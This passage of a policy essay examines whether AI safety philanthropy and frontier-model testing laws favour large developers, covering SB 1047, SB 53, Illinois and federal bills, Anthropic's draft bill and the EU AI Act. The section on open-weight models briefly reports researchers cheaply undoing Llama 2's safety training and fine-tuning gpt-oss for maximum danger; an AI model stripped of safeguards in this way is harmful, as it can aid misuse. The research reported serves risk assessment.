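The GDPR is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. It applies to companies of almost every size, exempting those with fewer than 250 employees only from some record-keeping, whereas the American laws exempt small companies from the expensive duties. An app can also cost very little to make, so a few thousand euros in legal fees may be enough to stop a developer from launching one. A frontier model is so expensive that testing adds little to the total cost.

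But the websites in Johnson and colleagues' study dropped small suppliers by choice, to protect themselves. Buyers of AI could do the same. Once the largest developers publish independent audits in 2028, a hospital or a bank may refuse to buy from any company without one. A legal exemption would not help a start-up then, because its customers would be requiring the audit. Nobody has measured this effect in AI. A cheap, standard audit that small companies could choose to buy would reduce it.

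### Open-weight models and the evidence on biological risk

Developers cannot recall open-weight models, and users can remove the models' safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Researchers who wanted to restrict open releases often pointed to biological weapons. In a November 2023 essay, *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn read every source on biological risk cited in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. The paper argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn thought none of the sources provided good evidence. The best were Anthropic's statements about its own tests, but outsiders could not see the data.

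Most of the other sources relied on one classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible viruses and explained in general terms how someone might obtain them. No comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so nobody could tell whether the chatbots had made it easier. 1a3orn found the same flaw in a newer study, in which 17 people questioned a version of Llama 2 without safeguards.

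1a3orn also reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had funded almost all of the papers that the essay criticised, and accused the funder of paying for research that would always give the same answer. The funding is documented, but 1a3orn inferred that it decided the results, and a counterexample soon appeared. In January 2024, RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee, published the study that Berger and Oehlsen cite, which had the comparison group 1a3orn had asked for. Teams spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot as well, and expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the plans.

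The main answer to 1a3orn's criticism of the evidence is that the papers were warning about future models. By the time there is proof that a model can help a terrorist, its developer may already have released it and be unable to recall it. That is a reason to test each model before an open release, but it isn't the evidence that 1a3orn found missing. It is more useful to ask, as Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024, how much an open model adds to what people can already do with the internet and closed models. They concluded that existing research was not good enough to answer this for most kinds of misuse.

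Later studies point in different directions:

- OpenAI gave 100 biologists and biology students a set of tasks in early 2024. Those who could use GPT-4 did slightly better than those who had only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- In April 2025, researchers led by SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model had answered 44% of a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.
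- In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet.
- In a trial by the research group Active Site, 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks resembling some of the steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with access to mid-2025 models completed the main series of tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet.

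Models clearly have much more knowledge than they did in 2023, but the only one of these studies that put beginners in a laboratory did not find that this knowledge helped them finish the work. Across all tasks combined, the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times, so they could not rule out a large benefit. These studies mostly tested closed models, so they don't show how much an open release would add. 1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023, and the case for special rules on open-weight models is now stronger but still incomplete.

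### Do the laws burden open release?

The state laws treat the release of an open-weight model much like any other release. None of them bans it, requires a developer to be able to recall a model, or says which safeguards a model must have. A large developer must write a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it, but the framework can allow open releases. The duty to report incidents may be lighter for open-weight developers, because when someone runs an open model privately, its developer has no records of that use and may never learn of an incident.

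New York's original bill would have been harder on developers of open models. It would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk, and these developers could not have counted on filters or on closing users' accounts when judging that risk. Legislators dropped the ban, which was the rule most likely to have favoured closed models.

The European rules are stricter. According to the European Commission, developers of free and open-source models can skip some of the paperwork unless a model poses systemic risk. If it does, they must reduce the risks like everyone else. They cannot monitor users, but they can act before release. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, although it could still use such information when someone put it in a prompt.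 OpenAI instead trained a copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and found it less capable in biology than o3, a closed model already on the market.

Many strong open models have been too small for any of these rules. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model behind DeepSeek's rise to fame in early 2025, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, is over the European line but below the American one. Newer open models may be larger, but their developers can also use better training methods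 to stay under the thresholds. Unless the Commission designates such a model individually, its developer can release it without running a single dangerous-capability evaluation.

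## Do the funders and the large companies back the same laws?

If investors in AI companies use safety philanthropy to protect those companies, the groups they fund and the largest developers should want the same laws, favouring testing and opposing liability. The record since 2024 only partly fits this. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the first major American bill to require safety plans and audits for frontier models, while the lobbying arm of a Coefficient grantee sponsored it. OpenAI and Anthropic later took opposite sides on a bill to limit developers' liability. The best evidence that the funding protects large companies is a draft bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices in 2026, but some of the bill's fiercest critics have links to Anthropic's investors.

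### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

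The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that used $300 million of computing power, the maximum would be $30 million for the first violation and $90 million for a later one. SB 53, which California passed a year later, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 gave victims no new right to sue, although its duty of reasonable care might have helped them in an ordinary negligence case.

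Three groups sponsored the bill. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a major Coefficient grantee. Another was Encode, which began as a youth movement for AI regulation. The third, Economic Security California Action, belongs to a network co-founded by Chris Hughes, a Facebook founder who has called for breaking up the company. So both people who worried about catastrophe and people who worried about market power supported the bill.

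OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July that it would support the bill only if he amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, rather than enforce safety standards before anything had gone wrong. Under its proposal, a court would consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had been careful. Anthropic also objected to the new state agency the bill would have created. Wiener dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's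 "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could leave out smaller models that were just as dangerous.

Defenders and critics of safety philanthropy both now cite SB 1047. Defenders point out that a donor-funded network sponsored the bill even though most of the companies that a barrier to entry would have protected fought it. Critics answer that Anthropic, in which those donors held shares, got the bill weakened and then gave it only lukewarm support.

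But Anthropic had asked for less oversight before release and more reliance on liability afterwards, the opposite of what we would expect if the charge were true. Liability for a catastrophe may be a weak threat to a company that could never pay the damages. If so, a preference for liability would be as suspicious as a preference for testing, and we could not infer much about motive from either.

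### California after the veto

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The bill was sponsored by Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead used to work at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic endorsed it that September, while trade groups representing other large technology companies opposed it. By then the bill had no ban on dangerous releases, no compulsory audits and no penalties tied to the cost of training.

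The donors' network and an incumbent therefore agreed on a much weaker law than the network had first wanted. Amodei disputes that Anthropic was the reason the law was weaker. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by thezvi, he wrote that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor".

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic backed both in August, according to CNBC, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed. An endorsement that late could not have helped pass them, so it is weak evidence of which laws OpenAI would have worked to pass.

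As introduced in 2025, SB 813 offered developers some protection from civil lawsuits if an IVO certified them. A company that backed those terms would be accepting tests in return for less liability, which is what the critics allege. The 2026 endorsements are therefore much stronger evidence for the critics' charge if the signed law keeps that protection.

### Bills about liability

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, two weeks after Megan Garcia told a Senate hearing about her son's death. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue a developer for a defective design or a failure to warn users of a danger. Its most visible supporters were child-safety groups, consumer groups and the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology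 design. No large developer publicly backed the bill when it was introduced.

That silence is consistent with the charge, but companies rarely campaign for a new right to sue them. A bill that would reduce their liability is a better test, because they must choose whether to accept a benefit.

Illinois provided one in 2026. SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the worst harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety and transparency reports, and it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer could escape paying. Wired reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill, and then that Anthropic opposed it and was lobbying against it. (SB 315, the audit law that Illinois passed that summer, was a separate bill.)

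SB 3444 is almost exactly the law that the charge predicts, since it offered companies protection in court in return for publishing safety work. OpenAI's support is good evidence that a large company can want such a law. But Tallinn and Moskovitz hold shares in Anthropic, which fought the bill. If their shares had determined the politics of AI safety, we would expect Anthropic to have supported it.

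### The federal bargain

Congress has not passed an AI safety law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law preemption.

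The technology industry had wanted preemption for years. Several prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, regretted this in *The Flood* and complained that the advertisements ignored its safety benefits. He explained that the groups expected a better deal later, and that their allies included labour unions and child-safety campaigners who would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models. The groups attacked the draft to protect state laws on other subjects, although the charge implies that they should have welcomed mandatory audits of this kind.

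In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which relies on IVOs. Fathom, the nonprofit that had proposed IVOs a year earlier, helped draft the language. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told one of the sponsors that the company supported the IVO provision.

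The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the measure with the broadest support among companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, which encourages companies to set up internal controls and work with an outside evaluator. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In the two years before the accord, some of the signatories had disagreed about every bill that would have required similar steps.

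Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" around themselves. He was talking about investors as much as regulators, because a company that looks like the safest bet can raise money and buy computing power more easily than its smaller rivals. Voluntary safety promises could give the leading companies this advantage without any new law.

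### What Amodei asked for first

Amodei called for mandatory testing in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted developers to test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other risks worse. Qualified outsiders would do the testing, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration inspecting aircraft before they fly.

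By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. He called some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

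The legal problem is antitrust. Competitors who agree to release better products more slowly may be breaking the law even if their reasons are good, so the plan would need an exemption from the US government, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out. By November Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were offering AI companies *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow it, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

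A limit on the pace of AI development that companies agree among themselves could easily favor whoever is ahead. Amodei preferred to set this limit by law for every American frontier developer, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Such a law would make a private agreement unnecessary, but it would still preserve the leaders' positions if it held everyone to the same pace.

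### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own bill, after Politico obtained a copy. A spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government a much narrower power to stop a model than Amodei's essays suggested. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or its escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could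 do so on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models without going to a judge.

Evaluators would register with the department, and companies could pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53 and its equivalents in New York and Illinois. But a year earlier, Anthropic had angered the White House by lobbying Congress against preempting state AI laws, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025).

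Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" and said the company deserved some credit for it. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which gave the government strong powers to write rules and to shut a model down in an emergency. He also criticised the lack of government licensing for auditors, who he said would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit. His comments appear with many harsher ones in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

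Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made the most serious objection. He read one clause as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend an AI model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Only the federal government could then act, and it would face what he called an "absurdly high bar". A judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer, but the draft listed no considerations in favor of suspension. He concluded that the draft would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does.

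Eight states suing OpenAI had asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. On Calvin's reading, the draft could have blocked such orders.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended Anthropic's draft bill as a translation of the company's June proposals. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his statement that the draft preserved state common law on liability. He also said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any law that did not limit regulation by the states or the federal government. He promised to make the states' remaining powers clearer and accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be "so high that the power never gets used". He pointed out that a court could halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its public release.

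Calvin then listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its warnings, including the draft. Amodei replied with costly decisions that he thought outweighed them, such as delaying the general release of the company's Mythos models for months and accepting biological safeguards strict enough to annoy customers. He also conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, according to thezvi.

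The draft fits part of the charge well. An incumbent proposed tests and reports, and in return would have gained protection from state regulators and from sudden government orders. But the draft would not have limited ordinary lawsuits for damages. Anthropic seems to have worried more about officials with the power to stop its models than about juries, and its experience in June gave it an obvious reason to.

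### The November proposals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. He proposed five elements for a federal law:

- Developers would assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.
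- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- An agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability and block models that did not meet them.

This goes well beyond the October draft, because evaluators would need a licence and the government could block a model without showing that a disaster was imminent. Amodei also wrote that any federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws in most areas.

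Erick Erickson complained in September that Amodei's first essay ignored liability. In the second, Amodei wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi. He argued that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He rejected the view that lawsuits alone could keep AI safe, and wanted regulation as well. His position rules out a liability shield like the one Illinois considered, but it stops short of strict liability, under which a developer would pay even if it had been careful.

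Anthropic has started to apply weaker versions of some of these rules to itself. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it plans to try a 14-day waiting period, rather than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require, and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Who would pay the evaluators remains open. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded testing, although it said in a company post quoted by CNBC that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The American Conservative puts the contract at $1 billion over five years.

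Bullock praised the November essay but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He said the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and that it attempted none of the sensible things the essay describes. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, thought even the stronger proposal could lead to "safety-washing or regulatory capture", because nobody can reliably tell which models will prove dangerous. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports both criticisms. It also reports a rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

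The politics had also changed between the draft and the essay. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Mowshowitz had accused Anthropic of trying to get preemption through while Republicans still held power. The essay could be a response to public criticism or to a Congress more likely to pass a strict law, and the dates fit both explanations equally well.

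### What the donors' grantees want

Many of the people who criticised Anthropic's draft have connections to Anthropic's investors. Mowshowitz has helped recommend grants for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund supported the Legal Priorities Project, which became Bullock's institute. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed punitive damages for some AI accidents, has been a fellow at the institute. So Tallinn has helped support both an institution that develops the case for liability and people who criticise Anthropic, in which he invested.

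Some of Tallinn's grantees would go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would probably destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, complained that Anthropic's draft would make it harder for a court to restrict an AI "that threatens all humanity". In 2025 Tallinn's fund offered to match up to $1.6 million in donations to MIRI. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, supported SB 1047, argued for strict liability for general-purpose AI in Europe, and organised a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

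Coefficient's record is closer to what the critics describe. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, but that was before MIRI began campaigning for a halt. Coefficient's leaders have praised SB 53, while Holly Elmore says Coefficient refused to fund PauseAI US. The Center for AI Safety is an important exception, because its lobbying arm sponsored the toughest of the California bills. Even so, Coefficient's choices have favored testing and transparency over liability or a ban.

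This difference between the two donors counts somewhat against the charge. Tallinn could profit personally from his Anthropic shares, whereas Moskovitz says he cannot. If private profit shaped their grants, Tallinn should be the more cautious of the two about funding people who want to shut AI companies down.

### Money in elections

AI investors spend heavily on politics, much of it to oppose laws that safety groups support. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wants a single national standard for AI instead of separate state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act.

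In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. According to thezvi, citing the reporter Teddy Schleifer, Meta planned to spend $65 million on its own campaigns but withdrew $25 million of it.

Public First is linked to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that attacked Trahan over preemption. Brad Carson, a former congressman, has helped lead both. There is no evidence that Anthropic's $20 million paid for those advertisements. But the money went to a network whose advocacy arm campaigned against trading away state laws, so it would have been a poor way to buy support for preemption. A few months later, Anthropic circulated a bill that would have traded those laws away.

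The other side's spending is also evidence against a common plan among the largest companies. OpenAI's president helped finance a campaign against the RAISE Act's author, which he would have had little reason to do if the act protected the largest developers from competition. However, he may want an even more favourable federal law, and his donations are his own rather than OpenAI's.

### Where the positions match

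| Measure | Positions | Fit with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | A Coefficient grantee's lobbying arm sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments. | **Poor.** Most incumbents fought a testing law. |
| SB 53 (2025) | Encode, the Secure AI Project and Anthropic supported it. Industry trade groups opposed it. | **Partial.** Safety groups and one incumbent agreed on a mild law. |
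| AI LEAD Act (introduced 2025) | Child-safety and consumer groups supported it. No large developer backed it at its introduction. | **Some.** Companies have other reasons to avoid new lawsuits. |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | OpenAI supported a liability shield. Anthropic opposed it. | **Good for OpenAI, poor for Anthropic.** |
| Trahan and Obernolte's June draft (2026) | Prominent safety groups opposed it because of preemption. | **Poor.** They rejected mandatory audits. |
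| FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) | OpenAI backed its IVO provision. | **Some.** An incumbent supported outside testing. |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. | **Good on testing.** On liability, it depends on SB 813's final terms. |
| White House accord (2026) | Six large companies signed it. | **Good for the companies.** It compels nothing. |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Anthropic circulated it. Encode and people linked to Tallinn's giving criticised it. | **Good for the company, poor for the grantees.** |
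| Superintelligence ban (introduced 2026) | Sanders and Casar proposed it. Amodei rejects a pause. MIRI, which Tallinn's fund supports, wants a halt. | **Good for Anthropic, poor for Tallinn.** |

The companies' support for a law depends more on its strength than on its type. All six signed an accord that nobody can enforce, while three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, which included audits, a ban on dangerous releases and large penalties. Anthropic supports more regulation than its rivals do, but the bill it took to Congress gave the government much less power than Amodei's essays recommend. Commercial self-interest would explain most of these choices even if philanthropists had no influence.

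The grantees and the large companies do not back the same laws often enough to fully support the charge that investor-funded safety tests protect those companies. They agree most on transparency and outside testing, which Coefficient and Anthropic both favour. They disagree on laws that would threaten a developer's freedom to build its next model, and Tallinn's grantees in particular have opposed the company he invested in over such laws.

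Bullock has suggested writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's November essay describes and judging Anthropic by whether its lobbyists support it. The new Congress could write the bill in January.

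## Does attention to catastrophic risk crowd out other remedies?

Talk of catastrophe could draw the public's attention, foundations' money or legislators' time away from other remedies. Experiments have found little sign that it distracts the public. Foundations are giving more to work on both catastrophic risk and present harms, though testing may soon have much richer donors. Governments have postponed or dropped several rules on present harms since 2025, but mostly because companies and politicians wanted less regulation in general.

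### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same for every topic. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

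The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. Whatever people had read, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The third and largest study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about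 0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's is unlikely, though a very small one is possible.

These experiments are weak evidence about legislators. A person filling in a rating scale can report more worry about everything, but a committee chair has to choose which bill gets a hearing. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas congressional staff may hear from the same advisers for years. A research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals simply being distracted, but leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A closer test would give legislative staff different briefings and ask them to rank bills competing for the same hearing.

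### Grants for testing and for other remedies

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. They want to reduce developers' influence over the technology, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). Several had already joined a $200 million pledge in November 2023 to support AI in the public interest.

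Humanity AI's first grants came to more than $18 million. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* reports that nine organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute and DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. Two of the best-known critics of AI safety philanthropy now have a large coalition supporting them too.

| Funding | Amount | Purpose |
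|---|---|---|
| Commitments to METR, announced August 2026 | About $71 million, raised in six months | Dangerous-capability evaluations and related research |
| Audacious Project funding for METR and RAND, 2024 | About $38 million | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
| Coefficient's grants to Epoch AI since March 2025 | $34.6 million | Tracking and measuring AI capabilities |
| Humanity AI, from 2025 | $500 million over five years | AI's effects on work, democracy, education, the arts and security |
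| Humanity AI's first grants, 2026 | More than $18 million | Part of the same programme |
| Economic Security Project's Anti-Monopoly Fund, 2019 | $10 million | Competition policy across the whole economy |

The amounts are not directly comparable. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year covers schools and the arts as well as audits, METR's donors may be paying over several years, and funders of competition policy rarely separate AI from the rest of antitrust. Still, METR raised 142 times as much in six months as AI Now received from Humanity AI, although AI Now has other funders.

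Investor-donors have paid for some research on present harms. In 2022 Eric Schmidt's philanthropy launched AI2050, a $125 million research programme whose list of problems to solve includes bias and toxic output as well as longer-term safety. It isn't clear how much of the money goes to each. The grant from Jaan Tallinn's fund to Cornell's responsible-AI lab was far smaller.

Coefficient gives priority to the worst risks, so it probably would not have spent its testing money on audits of hiring software or on antitrust work instead. It might have given the money to its global health charities or to other work on catastrophes. Tallinn would probably fund other efforts to prevent extinction. The Audacious Project chooses among charities in many fields, so METR's grant might otherwise have gone to a charity unrelated to computing.

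Displacement is more plausible at general-purpose foundations such as Pew and Packard, which both support METR and could have given that money to a civil-rights group instead. But Packard is also one of Humanity AI's ten members, so at least one foundation supports both causes.

The new fortunes from AI companies could reduce the influence of groups that work on present harms, even if those groups keep their budgets. If giving reached the $40 billion a year that Alexander Berger of Coefficient thinks possible, one dollar in 400 spent on testing would match everything Humanity AI plans to spend.

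### Europe's two timetables

The order in which the EU is applying its AI rules looks like strong evidence for the critics. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the duty to test the most powerful ones, began in August 2026. The duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start the same month, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

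The delay could become permanent for some systems. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change them. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might escape the act indefinitely. Companies therefore have a reason to sell their riskiest products early. Systems intended for public authorities will have to comply by the end of 2030, regardless of when they were sold.

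The companies that campaigned for a delay did not want testing rules instead. In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mistral asked the EU for a two-year pause, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Their letter, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, asked for the pause to cover the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reported, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

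Meanwhile, American technology companies were trying to weaken the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to two campaign groups cited in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025) reports that the American government lobbied against the code too. If these companies had seen testing as an easy substitute for other rules, they would have had little reason to fight the code.

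The same campaign groups found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business and 16% with nongovernmental organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the EU's wider plan to loosen its digital laws with companies' lobbying papers. Seven of the eight changes they examined closely matched what large technology companies wanted, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). A match doesn't prove that lobbying caused a change. For automated decisions, such as those about loans, the groups themselves concluded that insurers had mattered more than technology companies.

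There was also a practical reason to treat the two sets of rules differently. Developers of general-purpose models had a finished code to follow, but the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The trade body DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called a delay to the high-risk rules "urgent" because the standards would not be ready. AlgorithmWatch argues in *The AI Omnibus* that the Commission should have helped people apply the law instead of reopening it, and calls the result deregulation.

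Safety philanthropy may have had an indirect effect. Its grantees had spent years working out how to test powerful models, which made testing requirements easier to put into practice. If nobody pays for similar work on hiring or credit software, rules for that software will be easier to postpone. That is a reason to fund the missing work, but it doesn't show that funding for testing caused the delay.

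EU legislators agreed on a new rule on present harms while they were negotiating the postponement of others. The scandal over millions of sexual deepfakes made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok led Parliament and the member states to add a ban on "nudifier" tools, which the Commission had not proposed. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), the ban applies from December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material.

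### Present-harms laws in America

California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, have also been busy addressing present harms, which suggests that work on testing has not used up their legislators' time.

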